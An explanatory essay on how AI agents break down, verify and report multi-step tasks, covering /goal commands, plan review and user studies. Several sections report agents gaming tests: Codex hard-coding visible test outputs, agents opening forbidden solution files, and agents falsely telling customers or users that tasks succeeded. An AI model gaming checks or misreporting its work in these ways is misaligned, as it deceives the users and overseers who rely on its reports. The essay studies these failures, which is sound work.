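Suppose a job has ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of matching what the user wants. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten match is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An agent that is right about each step 95% of the time would get something wrong in about 40% of ten-step jobs. To get all ten steps right 95% of the time, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each. If it asked about three of the steps and got correct answers, its chance of getting all ten right would rise from 60% to about 70% (0.95⁷). A check that caught and repaired half of all misreadings would raise that chance to about 78% (0.975¹⁰).

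The steps in a real job aren't independent. An agent that mistakes the family for partygoers will choose the wrong town, house and street for the same reason. When errors share a cause like this, more jobs are entirely right than the formula predicts, but the failures are worse. The formula also treats every mismatch as equally serious, although the family may hardly notice being given an aisle seat.

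The position of a misreading in the graph also matters, because later subtasks build on earlier ones. If the agent is wrong about how far the family will travel, the error can affect all six subtasks that depend on the range, directly or indirectly, whereas choosing the wrong kind of train ticket affects no other subtask. Other things being equal, questions are therefore more useful near the start of the graph.

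*Beyond ChatBots* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes an error that spread in this way. A participant was planning a trip to the 2023 edition of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The system sensibly started by looking up the location, but it looked up the 2022 location and got that wrong too, giving Vancouver instead of New Orleans. The mistake carried over into later steps such as booking a hotel.

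A step can also depend on a single word. AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on Android phones, includes one that asks for the first calendar event after a certain time. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, point out that if the request says "after 3pm", the official check requires the event that starts at exactly 3pm. Their agents passed in 16 of 24 runs. Someone with a meeting until three would probably agree with the check, but it's also reasonable for an agent to exclude three o'clock.

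### How fine the steps should be

Models tend to split tasks more finely than people do. In Aghzal and colleagues' study, the reference plans averaged 3.0 steps, while the models' plans in ordinary language averaged 5.5. The models left out only 4.2% of the reference steps but split 29.5% of them into smaller ones.

Splitting steps into smaller ones can help an agent carry them out. In 68% of the cases where a model had split a reference step in ordinary language, the agent could carry out the pieces but not the original. However, splitting steps that were already compact sometimes made them harder to carry out.

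It makes sense to stop dividing a task once the agent has a tool for each step, can tell whether the step has worked, and won't have to make another choice that the user would care about. "Find houses" needs further division because it contains four unstated choices. "Open the booking site" is small enough for the agent, but reading it would waste the family's time. Since the best level of detail for the agent may be too fine for the person, an interface can show "Reserve the house" while the agent works from a longer list.

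Even well-sized steps don't guarantee the result. The agent can complete "Find houses" with five houses that are all above bars. It can also complete every subtask with results that don't fit together, such as a train that leaves on Friday and a house that is free only from Saturday. Or the plan may lack a subtask, such as booking the ferry to the island where the house is.

AndroidWorld has a small example of this too. In one task, the agent has to copy certain expenses from a notes file into an app. The right ones are marked with "Reimbursable" in their descriptions, but the task's check passes only if the copied descriptions omit that word. An agent that finds the right expenses and copies them word for word fails, and Favreau and colleagues' initial agents failed in all 24 runs. A person would probably recognise the word as a label for sorting, even without an explanation in the request.

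*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can finish a plan without reaching its goal, and reach the goal without finishing the plan. The study tested agents on 134 tasks in a simulated household. When DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model, followed a short plan and revised it after each step, it completed every step on all the tasks but achieved the goal on only 63% of them. With longer plans divided into subgoals, it completed the whole plan on only 37% of tasks but achieved the goal on 84%. Checking that subtasks are complete is therefore a poor substitute for testing the end state, which the next section covers.

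### Does splitting the work help?

The clearest positive result comes from Favreau and colleagues, whose system divides phone tasks among five agents. One writes an ordered list of subgoals, another tracks them, a third captures the phone's state, a fourth decides what to do next, and the last turns decisions into taps and typing.

The full system succeeded in 79.4% of runs on 90 of the AndroidWorld tasks, each run twice. A single agent doing all five jobs with almost all the same aids succeeded in 53.3%, which is 26.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). The paper dates from February 2026, but these figures come from new runs in November. On 62 short tasks, each a brief interaction with a simple web page, the full system succeeded 70.2% of the time and the single agent 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across a larger set of 92 short tasks, the five-agent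 system took a median of 96 seconds and the single agent took 38.

Favreau and colleagues attribute the 26.1 points to decomposition, but their single agent both lacked a separate planner to write the list of subgoals and had to keep everything in one context, the text available to a model when it makes a decision. We can't tell whether the benefit came from splitting the task, splitting the agent or both. The study doesn't include a single agent with a list of subgoals, which would be a useful comparison.

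In another experiment, they used a much smaller model for the planner and every other role except the deciding one, and success hardly changed (79.4%, against 78.9% when a leading model filled every role). When the deciding agent also used the small model, success fell to 10.0%. So a brilliant plan doesn't seem necessary. The gain may come from having any reasonable list, or from letting the deciding agent concentrate.

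The researchers have since improved the system, which now succeeds on 98.0% of runs across all 116 tasks. They didn't repeat the comparison with the improved version, so its five agents may matter more or less than before.

Aghzal and colleagues gave web agents good reference plans to find out where the agents fail. On 104 tasks on live websites, an agent based on GPT-5 nano succeeded only 36.4% of the time with these plans. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. Letting it revise its plan once after seeing the websites helped substantially, although the revised plans were less similar to the reference plans. All three models in the study were small and from 2025, and current agents are much better at using websites. The result still shows that a correct breakdown is of little use if the agent can't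 carry out the individual tasks.

### Plans that agents don't follow

A plan on the screen is useful to the family only if the agent follows it or tells them about changes. Oota and colleagues had three open-weight models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. On household tasks, software tasks and one set of web tasks, the agents carried out all the planned steps in order in 12 to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the test. On another set of web tasks, they did so in 42 to 68% of runs.

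Agents followed longer plans less reliably. On household tasks, they followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. At these rates, an agent would rarely follow our eight-step holiday plan exactly.

The standard is strict, because skipping one unnecessary step counts as a departure. It is also hard to apply. Two people who judged a sample of 100 runs agreed with each other only a little better than chance, and the judgments of the program that produced these figures matched theirs about as well.

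Oota and colleagues then compared this with programs that control how the agent uses the plan. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates:

| How the agent worked | Household tasks | Software repairs | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in view, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
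| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Writing a plan without enforcing it made little difference. Enforcing a fixed plan improved performance on household tasks but hurt it on web tasks, presumably because websites are less predictable. Giving subgoals to separate workers worked better than having no plan on all three tests, which fits Favreau and colleagues' results on phones.

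Trying several plans did best on two of the tests, partly because the agent gets several attempts. The method also requires that attempts have no lasting effects, so an agent could use it to tidy a simulated kitchen three times and keep the best result, but not to book a holiday.

A language model also rated the quality of the household plans, but its ratings barely correlated with success (never more strongly than 0.18). When a user is deciding whether to approve a plan, how well it reads is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

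### A goal or a workflow

These results seem to favour giving agents a structure. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, argues for the opposite. Published notes on his podcast interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Claude Code*, quote his advice not to "box the model in". He says people should provide tools, "give it a goal, and let it figure it out".

Cherny's reasoning goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. According to an account of an earlier talk by Cherny, published by AI Engineer (2025), this argument led the Claude Code team to put as little as possible between the user and the model. A workflow that a developer writes today builds in the developer's idea of how to do the job, which may keep a model from finding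 a better way.

Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, describes this in Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a conversation with Cherny. Ramp's engineers repeatedly removed structures they had built around a model because newer models made them unnecessary. They now want their colleagues to state "what you need to get done, not how to do it".

In the same conversation, however, Cherny recalls that a "dynamic workflow", in which the model directs a group of subordinate agents, enabled Claude Fable to pass some hard tests it had struggled with. Cherny recommends this when nobody knows the steps in advance, and used it to reduce a typical run of the team's automated software tests from about 18 minutes to 6. So Cherny accepts decomposition, and the dispute is mainly about whether a developer should fix the steps beforehand or the model should choose them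 as it works.

The studies don't settle this for the strongest models. Oota and colleagues used open-weight models, which were generally poor at choosing their own approach. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72.1% of household tasks when it picked an approach for each one, compared with 91.8% when it always tried several plans. Favreau and colleagues used a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which benefited from the five-agent structure on longer tasks. But neither study includes the latest models, and a structure that helps one generation may hinder the next. Cherny and Sengottuvelu have more experience with new models, but they offer anecdotes instead of comparisons, on a page that promotes Anthropic's products.

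Their examples also come from software, where success is easier to measure and users care less about how the agent gets the result than a family planning a holiday does. Sengottuvelu's engineers also limit the agent's choices by using prompts and tools to steer it towards the correct sequence of actions they have in mind, and by restricting what it can access. For the holiday, a reasonable compromise is to leave the search to the agent but fix the few points that matter to the family, such as reserving the house before buying tickets.

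### Subtasks as places to ask

A person may still need a task breakdown even if the model no longer does. Someone who sees "Plan the journeys" on a list may remember that one of the children gets carsick. Three research systems from 2023 and 2024 used this kind of prompting to combine elicitation with decomposition. They ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o and produced only plans and drafts, so they couldn't book anything.

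Ma and colleagues' system, ExploreLLM, split a request, such as planning a trip to Tokyo, into up to eight subtasks, each shown on its own card. Opening a card showed at least five options with checkboxes. Users could also enter personal preferences in a separate box, and these applied to all the cards. Eight people planned a trip with both ExploreLLM and ChatGPT. They liked seeing the parts of the trip laid out, and one said that without the list, "I feel like I will miss things." But the system left users to fill in the preference box on their own, and another participant complained that a travel agent would have known what to ask. The study was qualitative, and the researchers did not measure whether the plans were better.

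A year later, *Navigating the Unknown* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARE, which did ask users questions. One of its agents set the next milestone, such as understanding which hotels the user likes. Others then worked out what information was missing, wrote questions about it and put the easy ones first. A panel listed the needs found so far, and users could edit it. In a study with 22 people, mostly male students, 16 preferred CARE to a plain chatbot based on the same model. They found it made complex tasks easier to organise and gave them new ideas. One participant who wanted to learn baseball had never considered what style of coach would suit him until CARE asked. Participants also rated CARE's answers as more personal and more complete, but those differences could be due to chance. Since the plain chatbot tended to answer straight away, the study doesn't show whether people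 benefited from the milestones or simply from being asked questions.

*JumpStarter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the two. It first asks about the goal and then builds a tree of subtasks. When the user opens a subtask, it checks whether the step is small enough to act on and, if not, suggests splitting it further. This check was right 87% of the time, compared with 35% for a simpler version. If the step is small enough, the system selects the relevant earlier answers and writes a draft, such as an email asking a particular professor for a reference. If the user doesn't like the draft, it can ask more questions and try again.

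Ten people used JumpStarter and ChatGPT to plan personal goals, such as moving house or organising a family reunion. On average, they rated JumpStarter's plans 5.9 out of 7 and ChatGPT's 3.3. One person who was starting a YouTube channel told JumpStarter that they already knew how to edit videos, and its plan took this into account, whereas ChatGPT's plan covered editing at length.

In a separate test, six people who had recently achieved a goal, such as getting a driving licence, tried three versions of JumpStarter. All three built the tree, but only one asked questions. That version's subtasks scored 6.1 out of 7, against 5.3 for the other two, and its drafts scored 6.4, against 5.7 for the better of the others. The questions seem to have improved the plans beyond what the tree did by itself, but the group was very small and rated plans rather than results. One person who used JumpStarter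 lost confidence when they realised how much there was to do.

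## Telling the agent what counts as done

An agent can finish every subtask and still miss the goal, so it also needs a completion condition for the overall end state. In spring 2026, two widely used coding agents gained a `/goal` command for setting one. The user describes an end state, and the agent keeps working until it is reached. OpenAI added the command to Codex on 30 April (Willison, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, 2026), and Anthropic (2026) lists it among Claude Code's changes for 11 to 15 May.

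Willison calls the Codex command a version of the Ralph loop, a 2025 technique in which a program repeatedly prompts an agent to improve its last result.

### Two loops

An agent given an ordinary prompt works, returns a result and waits. If it is given a goal, it works, checks whether the goal's condition holds, and either continues or finishes. OpenAI recommends goals for jobs in which the user would otherwise keep typing "Keep going" or "Run the benchmark again". An ordinary prompt is better for a one-line edit or a simple question.

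Besides saving typing, a goal changes what each result is checked against. A developer who reads each result before sending the next prompt compares it with everything they wanted, including things they never wrote down. The goal loop compares it only with the written condition, and may do so dozens of times before the developer looks again.

### Codex audits its own work

A goal in Codex works like this:

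1. The user types `/goal` and the end state. The text serves as both the first prompt and the completion condition.
2. Codex stores the goal with the thread, meaning the conversation together with the files Codex has read, the commands it has run and their results. The goal doesn't apply to other threads.
3. Codex works until it would normally stop and wait.
4. It then continues only if the goal is still active and within budget, nothing else is running, and the user hasn't sent a new message.
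5. Before it may declare the goal complete, Codex has to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output.
6. If the evidence falls short, it chooses the next action. Otherwise, it marks the goal complete.

The budget limits how much text the model may process. When it runs out, Codex stops the main work, summarises its progress and any obstacles, and suggests a next step, but the goal doesn't count as complete. If Codex uses no tools in a continued turn, it doesn't start another automatically, which keeps it from generating text indefinitely without taking any action. The user can pause, edit or clear the goal at any time.

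Codex can open files and run tests during the audit, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's account of the work. But the same model does the work and audits it, so a misreading of the goal will probably recur in the audit.

### Claude Code asks a second model

Claude Code leaves the decision to a separate model. After each turn, it sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

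- Not yet met: Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- Met: Claude Code records the goal as achieved and returns control to the user.
- Impossible: Claude Code records the goal as failed and clears it.

This evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the transcript shows. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude can prove within the conversation. For example, a user can require every test in a certain folder to pass, because Claude can run the tests and the evaluator can then read the results. But if Claude changes the code afterwards, the evaluator has to notice that the results are out of date.

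Users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator also judges from the conversation. Claude Code automatically stops the loop if Claude goes several turns without using a tool. Setting a goal doesn't give Claude any new permissions, so in manual mode it still has to ask before taking actions the user hasn't already allowed.

A third design, for the Hermes agent, gives its judge even less information. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the judge sees the goal and roughly the last 4,000 characters of the agent's latest response. Hermes compensates with optional "gates", commands that must run successfully before it consults the judge. If a test suite used as a gate fails, the goal doesn't count as done, whatever the agent says. Hermes also pauses after 20 turns by default.

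### Six parts of a goal

"Improve performance" is a weak goal because almost any change could satisfy it, and nothing tells the agent when to stop. OpenAI recommends that a goal define six things. The table applies them to the checkout of an online shop:

| Part | What it settles | In the stronger goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | 95% of checkout requests take less than 120 milliseconds. |
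| Verification | What proves it | The checkout benchmark measures the time. |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | The correctness tests still pass. |
| Boundaries | What the agent may use | Only the checkout service, the benchmark's data and related tests. |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next attempt | Record what changed, what the benchmark showed and what to try next. |
| Stop condition | When to give up and report | If the benchmark can't run or no valid options remain, list the attempts, the evidence, the obstacle and what would help. |

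The agent has to keep going if the time falls only from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it falls below 120 but a correctness test fails. But the goal lets the agent use the benchmark's data and the tests without forbidding it to change them, so an agent could speed up the measurement instead of the checkout. Adding a constraint from Anthropic's advice, that no other test file may change, would help.

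Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes what the security firm learned in a joint project with OpenAI, using Codex to search open-source software for bugs. "Find bugs in [X]" was one of its worst goals. Codex couldn't determine when it was done and kept reporting bugs that had no practical effect. A very precise goal also failed. When the engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. A one-sentence description of the type of bug led to many, nine of which the engineers reported.

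The firm also found that when a goal asked Codex both to find bugs and to cover as much of the code as possible, Codex did one far better than the other. The engineers got better results by assigning each part of the code to a separate session. They now have Codex draft its own goals, look for ways a model could satisfy them with little effort, and close those loopholes before starting. These are practitioners' impressions rather than controlled comparisons, and the engineers already knew how to recognize a serious bug.

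OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests that users who can't yet define the outcome ask Codex to make a plan first, or to interview them and draft a goal with clear success criteria. The goal command itself doesn't elicit what the user wants.

### The holiday as a goal

A blogger, latoolboxdallan, argues in *What Goal mode is for* that goals suit conditions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an inbox is empty, and that an agent should be able to judge them without asking for the user's taste or opinion. The family's holiday is only partly like that. With all six parts, the request might become:

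> Find a house for four within 500 metres of a beach for seven nights in July, plus return travel, for at most 3,000 euros in total. Include links to every price and to the cancellation terms as proof. Do not pay for anything, and only consider options with free cancellation. Use these two booking sites and the railway's website. After each search, note which limit ruled out the most houses. If nothing fits, stop and show the three closest options and the limit each one breaks.

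The goal deliberately ends before payment. A coding agent can usually undo a failed attempt, but an agent that keeps trying until a condition holds could pay several deposits.

Some parts of the original wish fit a test better than others:

| What the family wants | A test the agent can run | How the house could pass and still disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3,000 euros | Add up all the prices. | The owner charges for bed linen and cleaning on arrival. |
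| By the sea | Measure the distance on a map. | A cliff lies between the house and the beach. |
| Able to cancel | Read the terms. | Free cancellation ends a week before a child falls ill. |
| Quiet | Search recent reviews for complaints about noise. | The house is new and has no reviews. |
| A good week for everyone | None before the holiday. | One of the four is bored by Tuesday. |

The price and the dates are easy to test, and a more carefully written goal would cover the cleaning charge. The family has to choose a testable substitute for quiet, and the agent will then look for houses that satisfy the substitute. The initial condition can't include preferences that the family forms only after seeing the options. Hermes lets users add criteria while a goal is running, and Codex lets them edit the goal, but somebody has to be watching to notice that a change is needed.

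Leaving "quiet" in the goal as a plain word may not help. *SCOUT* (2026), a safety system for agents that operate computers, instructs the model that judges whether a task succeeded to treat a vague end state, such as "clean up", as out of scope because it "pins down nothing to check". It would be unfair to fail the agent on a standard that nobody set, but a judge that applied the same rule to the holiday might ignore the wish for quiet and approve the house above the nightclub.

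Comparisons also need to be checkable. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) uses a judge that doesn't accept an agent's statement that something is "the cheapest" as proof. The family could ask for the cheapest house in a saved list of search results instead of the cheapest on the coast, so that somebody else can check the answer.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A measurable condition is a proxy for what the person wants, so an agent can meet the condition without giving them what they want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure but misses its purpose. Goodhart's law describes an older form of this problem, in which a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

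*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads a data format to a complete operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the first set, which tested features one at a time. The second set was hidden and combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, while a hidden one might join them, group the results and filter the groups. The specification required such combinations, and each task had a reference program that passed both sets.

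The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed:

Δ = visible − hidden

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenCode with three ways of repeatedly improving a program, including the Ralph loop. Nearly all the programs did very well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points whichever method it used. Large gaps were more common on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap.

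In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method ranked the table higher because it passed more of the visible tests.

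Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, as in the database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, but the second looks more like ordinary unfinished work, and some of the gap between visible and hidden test scores may exist only because the hidden tests were harder. Either way, a user who sees only the passed tests can't tell that anything is wrong. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken. Stronger models had smaller gaps in the study, so the gaps are probably smaller now.

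Tests can also leave out things that matter to the people who will use the code. The AI evaluation organisation METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes without telling them who had written each one (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

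Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, and accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and the newest model tested dates from late 2025. A sentence or two about the project's conventions would probably have prevented some of the rejections.

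### When the agent supplies the evidence

These studies gave agents tests written by others. An agent that has to devise its own test may choose one it can pass. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to design a game console chip that produced a picture exactly matching a reference. The agent compared frame 40 from its chip with frame 60 from its own model of the console, found no difference, and took this as proof that the pictures matched. Another agent program reached zero difference by fixing the remaining fault. The paper concludes from 35 reports in which an agent certified its own work that more checking can't replace giving the agent the right criterion.

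Sometimes agents report success without any test. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 36% of the 1,730 that failed, the agent told the customer that the job was done, for example by saying a refund was on its way when the database contained no refund.

Advani then asked five language models to tell such false successes from real ones by reading the records. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing words made them more likely to judge a task complete, whether or not it was. Any evaluator that relies on a transcript, including Claude Code's, may have the same weakness. But Advani didn't test the goal commands, the judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and test results in a coding session are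 stronger evidence than a polite closing message.

Newer models still falsely claim success, though the rates vary widely. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to control simulated robots and reported whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success in 3 of 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 or 13 of 75, depending on the software that ran it.

### How far constraints and checks help

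The obvious reply is that users can forbid the shortcuts and have somebody else check the result. Both measures work, within limits.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed programming tests to contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by violating the description. On short tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The wording helped much less on larger software tasks, where GPT-5 passed 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one. Letting it end the task by calling for a human then cut the rate to 9%. This supports OpenAI's advice to include a stop condition, although the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

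A constraint also has to anticipate the shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the solutions and the tests for 89 tasks in a folder that the agents could open, and varied what the agents were told. The table shows how often three of the five models opened those files:

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
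| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| Don't open files with solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this particular folder | 0% | 0% | 16.3% |

For GPT and Claude, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the forbidden files brought it to zero or close to it. Even when the prompt gave no warning, a note in the folder was meant to tell agents to stay out. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5 openly reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. In these results, naming the thing to avoid worked much better than a general instruction like "do it properly". But users can only name problems they foresee. The family can forbid a house above a bar, but may not think to forbid one beside a building site.

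A check is independent only if the evaluator looks at the result itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature for developers in which a separate grader compares the agent's output with the user's written criteria. The grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the grade. Advani's data also suggest that independent checking helps. False success made up 45 to 47% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. Other differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap.

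More thorough tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for one change may reject other valid solutions, as the phone test described earlier did when it failed agents for copying the word "Reimbursable".

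An independent grader also works from the criteria it receives. If the family defines quiet as no bar within 200 metres, the grader can check the map without trusting the agent, find no bar, and still approve a house next to a church whose bells ring at six every morning.

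## Letting the user check plans and decisions

The grader has no reason to reject the house next to the church, but someone in the family might object as soon as they read "a house on the church square" in the agent's plan. Many agents therefore offer plan review, in which the user approves or edits a plan before the agent carries it out. An agent may also make unstated choices later, as it works, and an interface can show these either as they are made or after the agent has finished.

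### Proposing, editing and accepting a plan

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source interface from Microsoft for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. A task goes through these stages:

1. The user types a request. If the lead agent finds it unclear, it asks a question.
2. The lead agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language and assigns each step to a specialised agent.
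3. The user edits the steps, asks for changes in the chat or requests a new plan. The agents start only after the user explicitly accepts it.
4. The user can watch the agents at work in a browser inside the interface. They can pause the work, take over the browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand back control. An agent that gets stuck can ask the user for help.
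5. If the plan stops working, the lead agent writes a new one and asks for approval again.
6. At the end, the user can open each step to see what the agents did, or ask about the result.

A separate mechanism deals with risky actions. The developers label each type of action in advance as never, maybe or always irreversible. The system can scroll a page freely, but it needs the user's approval to upload a file. Clicking a button might be harmless or complete a purchase, so a language model checks whether each click needs approval. This matters when the agent is booking a holiday, because it may click hundreds of harmless buttons before it reaches the one that makes the payment.

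Mozannar and colleagues expect joint planning to help in four ways. It can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent spends hours acting on it. It lets users contribute what they know about the method, such as that only the manufacturer's website sells the official charger for their laptop. Users may also plan better than the agent in some fields, and a plan makes the later work easier to follow. Other researchers have since tested these expectations.

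### What planning changed in a spreadsheet

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a planning mode for an agent in Excel. The agent first read the spreadsheet and asked about anything unclear. If users skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and included it in the plan. The plan had at most seven steps, each one sentence long. Users could edit it directly, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps and look at the result.

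In February 2026, 24 people used the agent once with planning and once without, always with the same language model. Half of them created a household budget and a personal schedule. The other half searched large tables for a holiday and a film. The researchers counted every requirement that the participants expressed and noted what had prompted it. The table gives the averages per task:

| When people stated the requirement | With planning | Without planning |
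|---|---|---|
| On their own initiative | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| In answer to the agent's question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| After seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| After seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

With planning, users gave 44% of their requirements in answer to clarifying questions. They gave 14% after the agent had already edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without planning. Users answered 88 of the 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan at all, and only two edited it directly.

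The final workbooks barely differed. Budgets made with planning had fewer tables than those made without it but covered similar things, and people searching for a holiday or a film used about the same number of columns either way. Of the 24 participants, 22 were very satisfied with the workbook they made with planning, and 23 with the one they made without it.

Most of the benefit of plan review seems to come from the questions, since the plan itself prompted only about 8% of requirements. The study can't prove this, because no group got the questions without the plan. The count also misses people who read the plan carefully and found nothing wrong, and the data don't distinguish them from people who approved it without reading it.

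Planning affected when people stated their requirements more than how many they stated. They expressed 6.5 different requirements with planning and 6.4 without. The timing hardly matters in a spreadsheet, because the user can ask for another column later. It matters far more when the agent makes bookings, because the agent may have paid a deposit before the user states a requirement. The tasks in this study were a poor test of the benefit of stating requirements early, because every mistake was easy to correct.

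Planning took a little longer, at 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8, although the agent produced about a third less text and people spent fewer turns on corrections. Most participants still preferred it, especially for longer tasks and for creating something new. Fourteen praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, though many of them never did. But the nine people who stated the most requirements at the start enjoyed working without a plan more. One participant found that way of working more natural: "You can just change your mind on the fly." Participants received a longer tutorial for the planning mode, which may have influenced their opinions. Microsoft has since added the feature to Excel.

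### Trusting a plan that looks right

Being able to edit a plan protects people only if they can tell when the plan is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and planning a trip to Japan. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Only some participants could edit the plans. Separately, only some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, while the others just received the result.

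People trusted the flawed plans nearly as readily as the good ones. Participants who couldn't edit the plans said they trusted them in 79 to 97% of cases, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plans didn't reliably make people's trust more accurate. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and admitted that a couple clearly needed another look.

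Editing also harmed the three correct plans, whose average scores fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the three flawed plans, only one improved, from 2.0 to about 2.4. That plan put two currency transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always skipped a transaction. Splitting the step solved the problem, but few people noticed. The task succeeded in 10 to 13% of cases when people could edit the plan, and never when they couldn't.

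Correcting the agent while it worked was somewhat more useful. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 3 to 6% of the time when nobody checked its actions, and 22 or 23% of the time when people could correct individual actions. Across all six tasks, however, no arrangement was reliably better than the others. People who were involved in planning or execution also found the work more demanding and were less confident in whichever part they had helped with.

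The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared, and current agents can carry out more than one action per step. Participants also had little reason to care about repairing someone else's television, and a correct result earned them a bonus of only five pence. People planning their own holiday would probably check more carefully. The finding about trust is harder to dismiss, because newer models write more convincing plans. The household tests of planning agents found that a tidy plan is weak evidence of success, even when a language model judges the plan.

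Part of the problem is that a list of steps shows what the agent will do but not what it has assumed. The family might approve "Reserve the house" but object to "Reserve the house today with a deposit that the owner keeps if you cancel."

### Repairing the rest of the plan

Many problems appear only after the agent has started, and a correction at that point can cause new trouble. If someone tells an agent in the chat that it has picked the wrong menu, it may rewrite the whole plan and repeat work it had already finished. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, describe a system that avoids this by dividing the plan into two parts:

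P = (C, U)

A repair may change the upcoming steps (U) but must not change the completed ones (C). If the family's agent has found a suitable house and then starts looking for flights instead of trains, the family can correct the travel steps without making it search for houses again.

Users can request a repair by editing the upcoming steps, writing a short instruction, or drawing on a screenshot to mark the button or field they mean. Drawing helps when several similar items are on the screen and words would be ambiguous. The system then proposes a revised plan, shows what has changed and waits for approval. It also stops a step and suggests another way forward if the agent seems stuck, repeating the same kinds of action while the screen hardly changes.

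Venkatesan and colleagues ran 38 difficult computer tasks without interventions, and 26 failed fully or partly. When they repeated those 26 with interventions, the results improved on 23, including 17 that succeeded completely. There were about two interventions per task on average, and each took less than half a minute. A typical one was "use the supplier dropdown on the left, not the archived list".

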